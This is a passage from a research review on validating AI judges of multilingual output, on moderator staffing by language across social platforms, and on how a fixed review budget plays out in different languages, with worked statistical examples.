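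The review covers papers available in November 2025, many of which used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may be considerably better, and some of the more recent results are encouraging.

### Encouraging results from newer judges

*An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. When an agent failed a task, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) decided what had gone wrong with its plan, such as confusing one person with another or changing a date. Annotators reviewed the judge's verdicts on failures in English, German, Arabic, Hindi, Kyrgyz, Igbo and Yoruba. Excluding cases where they were unsure, they confirmed 104 of 117 verdicts (88.9%).

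This shows that a judge can give sensible verdicts on tasks that began in Igbo or Yoruba, but not that it reads those languages well. The judge had an English version of each request and the correct answer, and the plans were also in English. Annotators had the same material, so they could often have confirmed a verdict without reading any Igbo. The result also combines all seven languages. If the 117 cases were evenly divided, each language had about 17. Even if annotators confirmed 15 of 17 verdicts in Yoruba, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 97%.

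In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a set of agent tasks from English into ten languages and used an AI system to attribute agent failures to a bad translation, a grading mistake or the agent itself. Five linguists checked 140 of these explanations and confirmed 128 (91.4%). The paper reports results for each language, and the ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

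| Language | Explanations confirmed | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 23 of 23 | 100% | 86–100% |
| Indonesian | 22 of 22 | 100% | 85–100% |
| Italian | 25 of 26 | 96% | 81–99% |
| Spanish | 27 of 29 | 93% | 78–98% |
| Portuguese | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Mandarin | 7 of 8 | 88% | 53–98% |
| Japanese | 15 of 22 | 68% | 47–84% |

Without Japanese, the overall rate would be 96%. In several Japanese cases, the AI system had blamed the agent and the reviewer blamed the translation. Japanese has plentiful data, so plentiful data doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well in a language. But five linguists covered seven languages, so the low Japanese figure might also come from one strict reviewer. None of the seven languages has very little data, so the table can't show how the system would do in Igbo.

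The same project used a second judge to decide whether an agent's written answer was acceptable. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones in every language, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 in Turkish and 0.97 in English and Chinese. But people had graded only the original English answers, which the researchers then machine-translated, assuming that the grades still applied. This avoids hiring Turkish graders, but it tests the judge on translated English answers, which may be easier to grade than an agent's own Turkish. If the translation turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the human grade would also be wrong.

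*Pushback in a Haystack* compared an AI judge with native speakers more directly. Two people per language labelled 200 lines of AI answers, marking phrases that praised, confirmed, questioned or rejected what the user had said. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the same lines. The table shows their agreement, measured by kappa.

| Language | Between the two people | Between people and the judge |
|---|---|---|
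| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The judge's agreement of 0.67 on Yoruba is respectable. The judge seems to have had difficulty with phrases that were not especially hard to classify, since the two Yoruba speakers agreed with each other better than any other pair. But part of the gap may come from the method, because outside English both annotators started from the same suggested labels, which would have made them agree more often.

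### Why it is easier to confirm a verdict than to reach one

The linguists who checked the *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* explanations and the annotators who checked the planning verdicts could see the AI's answer, so they only had to decide whether it was wrong. Judging independently, they would have had to read the text, find the problem and choose among all the possible categories. If two categories both seem reasonable, a reviewer will probably confirm the one the AI judge chose, even though they might have picked the other on their own.

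People also miss errors in work they are shown, like the translators who left up to a quarter of Riley and colleagues' false error marks in place. If reviewers treat a judge's wrong verdicts in the same way, and confirm all its correct ones, then:

confirmation rate = judge's accuracy + (1 − judge's accuracy) × share of wrong verdicts that reviewers accept

If reviewers accepted a quarter of the judge's wrong verdicts, a confirmation rate of 88.9% would then mean that the judge was right 85% of the time. If they accepted half, it would mean 78%. The correction is modest, and the judge in the planning study would still look useful. The correction could be larger when reviewers are tired or can't read the language well.

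Showing reviewers the AI judge's verdict saves time, which matters when reviewers are scarce. A reasonable compromise is to hide the verdict for part of the sample. If reviewers agree with the judge much less often when they can't see its verdict, those who can see it are confirming it too often. Planting some wrong verdicts would directly measure how often reviewers accept the judge's mistakes.

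### Validating a judge in a language nobody on the team reads

Cheng and colleagues faced the hardest case, with machine translations in more than 140 languages and no native speakers to check them. Because back-translation produced so many apparent errors, they used an AI judge that compared each translation directly with the English. Two models from different developers, Llama and Qwen, had to agree on each verdict.

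The researchers tested this judge on a control set with known answers, and it made no mistakes. But when it checked many pieces of text at once, it caught only about a third of the translations they had deliberately corrupted.

The argument for trusting the Twi translations then goes as follows:

1. Back-translation reports 317 apparent errors in Twi.
2. The judge finds almost none, so nearly all of the 317 must be false alarms.
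3. The judge is reliable, because it made no mistakes on the control set.

An AI judge that is reliable in a language where people have checked its verdicts may be poor at judging Twi. When its verdict on a Twi text conflicts with a back-translation, only someone who reads Twi can tell which is right, so the judge still depends on the fluent reviewer it was supposed to replace.

Requiring two models to agree helps less than it may seem. If each misses 20% of errors independently of the other, both will miss only 4%. But if both were trained on Twi text from the same few websites, they may miss the same errors, and the share missed by both could be close to 20%.

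The judge rated 92% of the sampled Twi text as faithful in meaning, 95% of the Sinhala and 100% of the Yoruba. Wijesiri and colleagues gave professional translators Sinhala drafts of other texts from the same translation model, NLLB, and the translators left only 2% unchanged. Both results could be right, because game instructions are short and the translators were free to improve the style, but a Sinhala speaker would need to read the game text to check.

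Researchers can partly test an AI judge without a fluent reader by changing a number in a translation, deleting a sentence or pairing the translation with the wrong original, then checking whether the judge detects the error. A judge that misses such crude errors is useless, and even one that catches them might miss an unnatural phrase or a wrong medical term. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They label the translations as machine-checked, replace any text the judge rejects with English, and accept that native speakers are the only solution for the weakest languages.

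### How many human labels a validation needs

Breaking the circle takes a sample of outputs that fluent reviewers have judged for themselves. A standard formula gives the size of a random sample:

number of outputs = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected proportion and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. If a judge is likely to agree with people 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 140 outputs.

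Overall agreement can be misleading, though. If only 7% of translations are faulty, a judge that passes everything is right 93% of the time. An organisation that wants to release text without human review needs to know how many faulty outputs the judge passes. The table uses the Seattle hospital's rates of serious errors, 7% in Spanish and 92% in Somali.

| What to measure | Assumption | Outputs to label |
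|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, within 5 points | About 90% | 140 |
| Share of passed outputs that are faulty, within 5 points | About 27%, as in the Indian project | 300 passed outputs |
| Whether fewer than 1% of passed outputs are faulty | Reviewers find no faults | 300 passed outputs |
| Share of faulty Spanish sections caught, within 10 points | About 80% | 890 |
| Share of faulty Somali sections caught, within 10 points | About 80% | 70 |

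The last two rows differ because measuring the share of faulty outputs that a judge catches takes about 62 of them, and a random Spanish sample contains few. Showing that a judge catches errors therefore takes far more labels in a language where the output is good. Planting errors would reduce that number. In Somali, correct sections are scarce, so measuring false alarms would take the larger sample.

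For most purposes, about 300 outputs per language is a sensible minimum for testing an AI judge. Two people should label each output, because if only one does, a disagreement with the judge could be the reviewer's mistake. Annotators in *CULTIVAR* took one to four minutes per sentence pair. At that rate, the 600 judgments would take 10 to 40 hours per language, plus time to settle disagreements. For 140 languages, the total is 1,400 to 5,600 hours. That is little work for a company that will use the judge on millions of outputs, but a hospital with a few dozen leaflets in Somali could have someone read all of them in less time than it would take to test the judge in Somali.

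A judge needs testing again when its model or instructions change, as the failure of the batched version in *Skill Issue* shows. If reviewers recorded their own judgments of the text, the organisation can run the new judge on the same outputs and compare its verdicts with theirs, without anyone rereading the text. If they only confirmed or rejected the old judge's verdicts, much of that work can't be reused. Either way, reviewers have to label new outputs when the system that writes the text changes, because it may make different kinds of error.

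## How many reviewers each language has and who does the work

Testing an AI judge in one language takes two fluent reviewers and up to 40 hours of work, so it depends on how many such people there are and whether anyone employs them. Companies rarely say who reviews their AI systems' output. The best counts by language come from a related job, content moderation, in which people decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules.

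Moderators mostly read text written by people, but they need much the same language skills as reviewers of AI output. Their work also overlaps with checking decisions made by software. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems made 81% of the removals of ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta audits random samples of those decisions.

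### Moderators by language on four platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderators' language skills. In the table, the figures for Facebook and Instagram come from Meta, and those for X come from its *DSA Transparency Report*. The TikTok and YouTube figures come from the *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate. A dash means the source doesn't list the language.

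| Language | Meta, Jan–Jun 2025 | TikTok, Jul–Dec 2024 | YouTube, Jul–Dec 2024 | X, Apr–Sep 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 310 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 160 | 264 | 5 |
| German | 635 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| French | 606 | 509 | 276 | 67 |
| Italian | 343 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Polish | 135 | 146 | 230 | – |
| Dutch | 111 | 99 | 53 | – |
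| Bulgarian | 60 | 38 | 22 | 1 |
| Danish | 23 | 15 | 19 | – |
| Latvian | 3 | 22 | 11 | – |
| Estonian | 3 | 17 | 10 | – |
| Maltese | 1 | – | – | – |
| Irish | 0 | – | – | – |

The X column counts people by their primary language. X also lists secondary languages, including Spanish for 41 people and Polish for one, but those people are already counted under their primary language.

Meta had about ten times as many reviewers for Spanish as for English, while X had 74 times as many for English as for Spanish. Meta's ratio is less extreme than it looks because its Spanish and Portuguese numbers seem to include teams that work worldwide, and it has more English reviewers for countries outside the EU. Platforms also employ many moderators who don't need a particular language because they review things like nudity in images. YouTube lists 5,747 of them, and Meta has about 4,600.

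For a language whose EU speakers live mostly in one country, dividing Meta's reviewers by Facebook's users in that country gives a fairer comparison. Croatian had about 24 reviewers per million users, Bulgarian 13, Italian 9, Polish 6 and Latvian 3. These figures are approximate because the same people also cover Instagram, and some may cover a neighbouring language. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok's Croatian moderators also looked at Serbian posts. Polish had less than a quarter as many reviewers per user as Croatian, and a lack of speakers can't explain the gap because Polish has far more speakers.

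When one of the smallest languages, such as Maltese, has only one reviewer, nobody else can give a second opinion on a post, take over when the reviewer is ill, or independently recheck a decision that a user disputes. According to Euronews, TikTok had no Maltese or Irish moderators in the first half of 2024. The company said that it covered at least one official language of every EU country. This can also be true, because English is an official language of both Malta and Ireland.

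Meta also reports how often it restored content that its software had removed. The rate was 24.7% in Maltese, 6.4% in Estonian and 6.3% in Irish, which had no reviewers. The software may make few mistakes in Irish, or Meta may have nobody who can recognise them, so a low reversal rate is as hard to interpret as a low edit rate.

### Moderators relative to the amount of content

A language with more posts needs more moderators, so raw counts don't show which languages a platform favours. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compares each language's moderators with its volume of content, using English as the yardstick:

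relative allocation = (moderators ÷ content in the language) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English content)

A language at 50% has half as many moderators per post as English.

Tonneau and colleagues averaged the moderator counts in reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024, and treated any EU language missing from a report as having no moderators. They had to estimate the volume of content, using 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. A program identified the language of each item, and the researchers adjusted its results using labels from native speakers.

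X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. The rate for Portuguese was 9% of that, and the rates for Arabic and Spanish were 7%, or about two moderators per million daily posts. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. Only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English.

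In late 2024, YouTube had almost twice as many moderators for English as for all the other EU languages on its list combined. Relative to the amount of content, however, most EU languages had more moderators than English, though Spanish and Portuguese did not. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South, which the researchers take to include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

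The YouTube estimates must be rough for small languages. A language used in one video in a thousand would appear only about 26 times in the sample, so chance alone could put its estimated volume off by more than a third. The X estimates may overstate how well staffed English is. DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) reported that all 2,294 of X's moderators were skilled in English, but some of them may mostly moderate other languages. Still, the English count would have to be about 14 times too high to account for the whole gap with Spanish.

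According to Tonneau and colleagues, 16 million users on X (14% of its EU users), 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat had no moderator for their national language. Those users don't always post in that language, though. In the countries concerned, the languages without moderators made up an average of 31% of tweets.

Spanish and Arabic each have hundreds of millions of speakers, and Meta's 3,045 Spanish reviewers show that a company can recruit large numbers of people for this work. X's allocation of reviewers was therefore its own choice, and it seriously affected coverage. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that Twitter's 2023 staff could have reviewed about 25% of hateful posts in German but only 1% in Spanish. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that regulation, advertising income and the amount of harmful content may influence such choices.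 Richer markets bring in more advertising, but moderators there also cost more. The published counts don't show which factor mattered most.

They also don't show whether English has enough moderators. A language could match English's allocation and still have far too few.

### Cuts since 2024

Platforms have since cut their moderation teams. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today. The number had already dropped to 3,674 by late 2025. Over 94% of the videos and other uploads that TikTok removed in early 2026 came down automatically, without human review.

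Meta reported about 7,700 or 7,900 reviewers from late 2024 until March 2026, then about 5,900 in its next report, as Social Media Today also noted. The total doesn't show which languages lost reviewers. Two-thirds of Meta's reviewers in the 2025 table worked in Spanish or Portuguese, so most of the cuts could have come from teams that also serve Latin America.

For a small language, even a modest cut can remove much of the team. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("A glossy picture of transparency") found that the number of Danish-speaking moderators at TikTok had fallen from 27 in 2023 to 11. X reported one Dutch-speaking moderator in 2023 and listed none in 2024, when it had 8.4 million monthly users in the Netherlands.

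Some of these changes may come from how companies count. TikTok reported six Estonian moderators in the first half of 2024 and 17 in the second, while its Croatian team grew from eight to 29. It may have hired that quickly or started counting people who also work in other languages. The European Commission introduced a standard format for the reports, but companies first used it in reports published in February 2026.

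The amount of checking can fall even when the number of reviewers stays steady. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. Meta's number of reviewers hardly changed that year.

### The annotation scarcity paradox

Staffing choices explain the shortage of Spanish moderators on X, but a company may have trouble finding reviewers in a language with much less data. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that this problem is getting worse. The "annotation scarcity paradox" is the friction that arises when developers can build and expand language models faster than communities can supply the people, including annotators and linguists, needed to evaluate them properly. Marivate also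 includes the community's say in how the evaluation works.

Marivate attributes the problem partly to a change in what AI systems do. Earlier systems often did narrow tasks that researchers could score automatically. A system that writes freely needs someone to judge whether its text is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate, which takes more than being able to read the language. A developer can also add dozens of languages at once, while a good reviewer may need years of training. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with their translated text games.

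The survey illustrates the shortage with figures on how many languages have AI tools or benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

| Region | Languages | Languages with tools or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | At least 150 with speech recognition, 64 in a major benchmark, 20 in a regional language model |
| Southeast Asia | About 1,300 | 36 in the SEACrowd collection |
| South Asia | About 800 | 29 in the IndicGenBench benchmark |
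| The Americas | Over 1,000 indigenous languages | Fewer than 25 in benchmarks |

These figures show how few languages have any AI evaluation, but not how many reviewers each language has. A language can have no benchmark and still have thousands of teachers and journalists who could judge a text. Marivate writes that suitable evaluators are "exceptionally scarce" for many low-resource languages, but doesn't estimate how many any of these languages has.

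The survey is a critical narrative review, so Marivate chose representative papers to support an argument and did not search the literature exhaustively. Marivate works at the University of Pretoria and the African AI company Lelapa AI, and says that taking part in this field shaped the argument. The review is a well-informed account of what researchers experience, but it can't establish how large the shortage is or how much of it comes from a real lack of qualified people.

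### Whether the people are missing or just not hired

Marivate's definition combines two situations that need different remedies. In one, hardly anyone has the necessary skills, so somebody has to train more people. In the other, skilled people exist but nobody has hired them, offered them enough money or earned their trust.

Research by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, supports the second explanation for several large languages. CDT spent 18 months studying moderation in four languages it classes as low-resource: Maghrebi Arabic (about 100 million speakers), Kiswahili and Tamil (about 80 million each) and Quechua (about 10 million). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results, using interviews with moderators, company staff and others, and a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

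Some language-technology experts had already collected examples of particular dialects, recruited students and friends to label them, and published the results. Many of these experts felt that technology companies ignored them. These languages therefore have people who could train or supervise reviewers, even if there are too few to read every post.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages. Small companies interviewed said that large technology firms often wanted their tools and data, but only for free. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said the company had proposed that the linguist's group work for it as volunteers.

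One specialist who had worked at Meta said its safety team put the US first because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. Shahid and colleagues also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the US, where it had 10% of its users. *Inequalities and content moderation*, which focuses on Africa, likewise blames companies for neglecting markets they see as unprofitable.

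The interviewees were not a random sample, because Shahid and colleagues recruited them partly through one another. People who sell moderation tools also have an interest in saying that companies should pay for them. Still, the interviewees' account fits the staffing figures that the companies publish.

Elswah and colleagues found that moderators for non-English languages were often underpaid and overworked, spending long hours on disturbing material with little psychological support. The low pay is only weak evidence that qualified people are plentiful. Companies would normally offer more if workers were scarce, but four outsourcing firms (Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix) dominate moderation in the languages CDT studied, and when there are only a few employers, they can keep wages low even if workers are hard to replace. The low pay is stronger evidence that some qualified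 people would do the work for more money.

Pay rates for individual languages would help show whether low pay contributes to the shortage of reviewers. Meta says its contracts with outsourcing companies require high-quality support for reviewers in areas including pay, but its report gives no amounts. A company could test this directly by advertising the same review job at two rates. If the higher rate attracted many more qualified applicants, the shortage would be at least partly due to low pay.

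Most of the qualified recruits for the hallucination study described earlier left, even at $14 an hour. They had to know English as well as their own language, and a hospital would also want reviewers with some medical knowledge. Each extra requirement rules out more people, so a language with millions of speakers can still have few who are able to check a translated leaflet on epilepsy drugs.

Some communities may also be unwilling to work on a company's terms. Marivate describes a history in which outside institutions used speakers' language data and labour but gave them little recognition, money or control. Several communities have drawn up licences that let them decide how others use their language data. Agreeing on such terms takes time, so a company that wants 300 labelled outputs by next month may conclude that no reviewers are available.

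Reviewers are truly scarce for a language like Ikema, which has about 1,300 speakers, and no employer could quickly find a large team at any wage. Tamil and Maghrebi Arabic have far more speakers, and calling all three languages low-resource hides this difference.

### Reviewers who read the wrong dialect

A count of moderators can also overstate how many people are able to judge a given text. Elswah and colleagues found that companies often had moderators from one country review posts from across their region, including posts in dialects they didn't speak. This led to many errors, though the study doesn't count them.

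In Maghrebi Arabic, for example, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia each have their own vocabulary, and the same phrase can have a different meaning or tone across the region. A Moroccan moderator who is listed as an Arabic speaker on a staffing list may understand most of a Tunisian post and still miss the word that makes it an insult.

Suppose a company has nine moderators, three from each of three countries, and receives equal numbers of posts from each country. If it assigns posts at random, only a third will reach a moderator from the same country. Sorting the posts by dialect first would get every post to such a moderator without extra staff.

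JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, similarly gives moderators content in their native language. Elswah and colleagues found that users were highly satisfied with this approach but weren't sure it would work on a much larger platform. Sorting posts by language also requires software that recognises the language. Specialists told Shahid and colleagues that data-collection tools often mistook local languages for English when people typed them in Latin letters or mixed them with English words. A post sorted by such a tool could end up with an English-language moderator.

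Reviewers need to know the political context as well as the dialect. One Swahili specialist described how people spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they had taken over a popular song, "Sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"). A fluent Tanzanian who hadn't followed the Kenyan campaign could easily read the phrase as a harmless quotation.

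Pooling also affects the tools that reviewers use. Kenyan researchers complained that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over newer varieties, while Tanzanian researchers complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. Reviewers in the two countries would have to correct the same "Swahili" draft for different reasons.

"Quechua" covers even more variety, since it is a group of languages. CDT looked at Central and Southern Quechua and at the Kichwa of Ecuador and the Amazon. Some users told CDT they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate it. The lack of moderation gave them more freedom to speak, but it leaves Quechua speakers with little protection from threats or hate speech in the language.

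English has this problem too. Elswah and colleagues found that companies sometimes gave English posts from anywhere in the world to moderators who had a basic understanding of the language. Even with a large English team, the person reading a Nigerian or Scottish post may therefore not understand it.

### Unpaid reviewers

Where companies don't pay for review, volunteers and academics do some of it. The local experts in the CDT study relied on students and friends to label data. *CULTIVAR* used its own co-authors as reviewers. This can produce careful work, but it uses up the time of the few specialists a language has. It also makes review look cheaper than it is, because the hours don't appear in anyone's budget.

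X also relies on volunteers through Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's. A note needs ratings from people with different political views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which examines Community Notes in Greek, points out that a small language may have too few raters for this even if the raters reflect the range of views among its speakers.

Suppose a language has ten active raters, five from each political side, and each rates one note in five. The average note then gets only one rating from each side. With 1,000 equally active raters, split the same way, it would get 100 from each side. A rule meant to make volunteer review more reliable is therefore much harder to satisfy in a language with few raters.

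In 2024, X had about 1.9 million monthly users in Greece but only one moderator who spoke Greek, as a secondary language.

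## What a fixed review budget buys in different languages

An organisation that can't check everything has to decide how many hours of review each language gets. The simplest plan is to give every language the same number. What those hours achieve depends on how often the AI system makes mistakes in the language, how many of those mistakes reviewers notice, and how long it takes to read and correct the output.

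### The cost of checking one item

A rough model needs four quantities:

- p, the error rate before review
- d, the reviewer's detection rate
- r, the minutes it takes to read an item and judge it
- c, the minutes it takes to repair a faulty item

A reviewer reads every item they are given but repairs only the errors they notice, so the average time is:

minutes per item = r + d × p × c

Dividing the budget by this time gives the number of items reviewed, and dividing that number by the total number of items gives coverage. The residual error rate is then p × (1 − coverage × d), as before. The model assumes that reviewers pick items at random, repair errors perfectly and never change an item that was already correct.

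In this invented example, an agency has 10,000 short texts in each of two languages and 100 hours of review for each.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Reading time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Repair time | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average time per item | 1.12 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Items reviewed | 5,357 | 2,069 |
| Faulty items corrected | 214 | 310 |
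| Residual error rate | 2.9% | 21.9% |

Language B's reviewers corrected more errors per hour than language A's (3.1 against 2.1) because they came across more of them. But language B started with 2,500 faulty texts, and 100 hours of review corrected only a small share of them.

With a budget that covers only a fifth of the items, language B would gain far more from better drafts than from reviewers who read faster or catch more errors. Cutting the AI system's error rate from 25% to 15% would lower the residual error rate to 12.9%. Halving the reading time would lower it only to 20.3%, and raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% only to 21.0%.

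The assumption that reviewers leave correct items alone is optimistic. In Nepali, they apparently changed more than half of the test questions even though these were valid. If language B's reviewers spent six minutes restyling one correct text in five, their average time would rise to 3.8 minutes and they would review about a quarter fewer items.

### Why one reading may not be enough

In 483 hours, one reviewer could read each of language B's texts once. That would still leave 10% of them faulty, because the reviewer misses 40% of the errors. A larger budget would not lower that figure unless some texts were read more than once.

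If a second person reads the same texts and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the errors. Two readings of everything would leave 4% of the texts faulty. To reach 5%, both people would have to read about 95% of the texts, which takes about 835 hours. Having one person read everything and the other reread 83% of the corrected texts takes slightly less time (811 hours). By comparison, a single reading of everything in language A takes 187 hours and leaves 1% faulty.

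Independence is a strong assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, discusses the classic evidence against it from programming. Knight and Leveson found that teams working separately made correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee explained this by supposing that some inputs are hard for everyone. Translation errors probably also vary in how hard they are to catch. Any reader will notice a garbled sentence, while a plausible but wrong drug name could get past several people.

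Suppose that half of language B's errors are obvious and a reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and a reviewer catches 30%. The average detection rate is still 60%, but now 25% of the errors escape both people:

share missed by both = (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 0.25

Two full readings would then leave 6.25% of the texts faulty, so reaching 5% would take three reviewers and about 1,170 hours in total.

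A second reader adds less when both readers have the same weakness. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which people sorted research abstracts by relevance. Single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. Pairs would have missed 1.8% if their misses were fully independent, so the second reader was nearly as useful as the simple model predicts. The same review also describes a test in which English-speaking reviewers judged articles in other languages. Even with two people checking each article, they wrongly excluded 6 of 53 relevant ones (11%). The tasks differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a second reader is of limited use if neither reader knows the language well.

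If a language has only one reviewer, that person can at least read the text again. Riley and colleagues found that translators noticed errors they had missed the first time, even when they were going back over their own error marks.

Some items don't need a second reading. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method for predicting when another person's label for an image would confirm the majority. In simulations, it removed 35% of the repeat labels with almost no loss of accuracy. The predictions relied partly on how ambiguous the image was and how skilled the worker was. A project with two reviewers and a few hundred texts would have little data for estimating either.

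### Ranking posts so that people read the worst first

The model so far assumes reviewers choose texts at random. With triage, software ranks the outputs so that people review the most likely problems first. The largest test of triage across languages concerns hate speech written by people, not AI output. It is part of *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 audit of Twitter mentioned earlier in the discussion of moderator numbers.

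The researchers started with all 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. They sampled 45,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 45,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Two-thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favoured tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies and shares. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy. On average, 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages were hateful. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

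The researchers then tested whether software could have done better. It was a poor replacement for moderators. Any cut-off score that caught most of the hateful tweets also flagged many harmless ones, partly because offensive tweets that attacked no protected group looked similar to hateful ones. GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes or no for each tweet, had the same problem. But the classifiers that gave scores ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. Finding that many by reading at random would mean reading half of all tweets, about 16 times as many.

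The simulation combined this ranking with human review. It sorted tweets by their hatefulness score multiplied by the logarithm of their early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), so that moderators saw likely hate with a large audience first. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators read each tweet:

tweets reviewed per day = moderators × 100 × 8 ÷ 3

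One moderator therefore covered about 267 tweets a day. The researchers measured success as the share of engagement with hateful tweets that removing them promptly would have prevented. They used engagement as a stand-in for how many people saw the tweets.

With the staff that X reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of this exposure to hate speech in the six languages with published staff numbers. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators working on hate speech were enough for a large reduction in German, while at least ten times as many were needed in Arabic.

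Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with 16.6% for reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets. Two-thirds of hateful tweets attracted no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% attracted 80% of the engagement.

Two assumptions affect these costs in opposite directions. The simulation has three people read every tweet, which probably exaggerates the number of moderators a platform would use. With one reader per tweet, the staff needed to prevent 80% of exposure falls from 21,665 to 7,222. But the simulation also assumes that moderators recognise all the hate they read, so it shows no loss from dropping two of the three readers. The study's annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful (a kappa of 0.50), so a single moderator would surely miss some.

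### Why Arabic needed more moderators than German

Arabic might need more moderators than German because it has more tweets or because software is worse at finding the hateful ones. Arabic made up 6.6% of original tweets and German 0.7%. If the software had ranked tweets equally well in both languages, moderators would have needed to read the same share of tweets in each, and Arabic would have needed about nine times as many moderators. Volume alone could therefore explain most of a tenfold gap, though the true gap may be larger.

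The best classifier also did worse in Arabic, with an average precision of 0.08, compared with 0.12 in German. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the others, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The random samples contained almost the same number of hateful tweets (76 in Arabic and 74 in German), so the difference can't be explained by hateful tweets being rarer in Arabic, which would lower the score. With so few examples, though, both scores are imprecise. The Arabic annotators also agreed with one another less than the German ones did, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may reflect doubtful labels.

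The published costs suggest that tweet volume leaves much of the difference in staffing between languages unexplained. Dividing the costs by the assumed wages gives roughly 2,000 moderators for English, French and German together, out of the 21,665 needed to prevent 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages. Those three languages had 56% of the tweets but needed only about 9% of the moderators. Average precision doesn't fully explain the difference either, since English scored 0.11, hardly better than Arabic. It counts every hateful tweet equally, while exposure depends on how the software ranks the few that many people see. In some languages the samples contain only a few dozen of these widely seen tweets, so it remains uncertain exactly how much of the difference comes from volume and how much from detection.

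Detection quality also depends on the definition of hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, counted attacks on political groups as hateful, and these made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. The best German classifier scored 19% in that study and 12% in the later audit, probably partly because the audit followed the narrower definition in Twitter's policy. An organisation that redefines what counts as an error may also find that its triage works less well.

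A larger team of moderators need not cost proportionally more if wages are lower. The simulation used hourly wages of $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic, based on prices in Germany and Egypt. At those wages, an Arabic team ten times the size of the German team would cost about three times as much. Review looks affordable only if companies hire at Egyptian wages, and moderators for non-English languages already complain of low pay.

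### What carries over to AI output

Ranking can also help reviewers of AI output, even where no program is reliable enough to decide by itself which items to release. It will probably save them less reading than it does in hate speech detection, because AI errors in some languages are much more common than hate speech. When hate speech appears in one tweet in 350, ranking can spare people a lot of reading. If a quarter of the texts are faulty, even a perfect ranking can only quadruple the share of faulty texts in the reviewers' pile, and reviewers still have to repair the errors they find.

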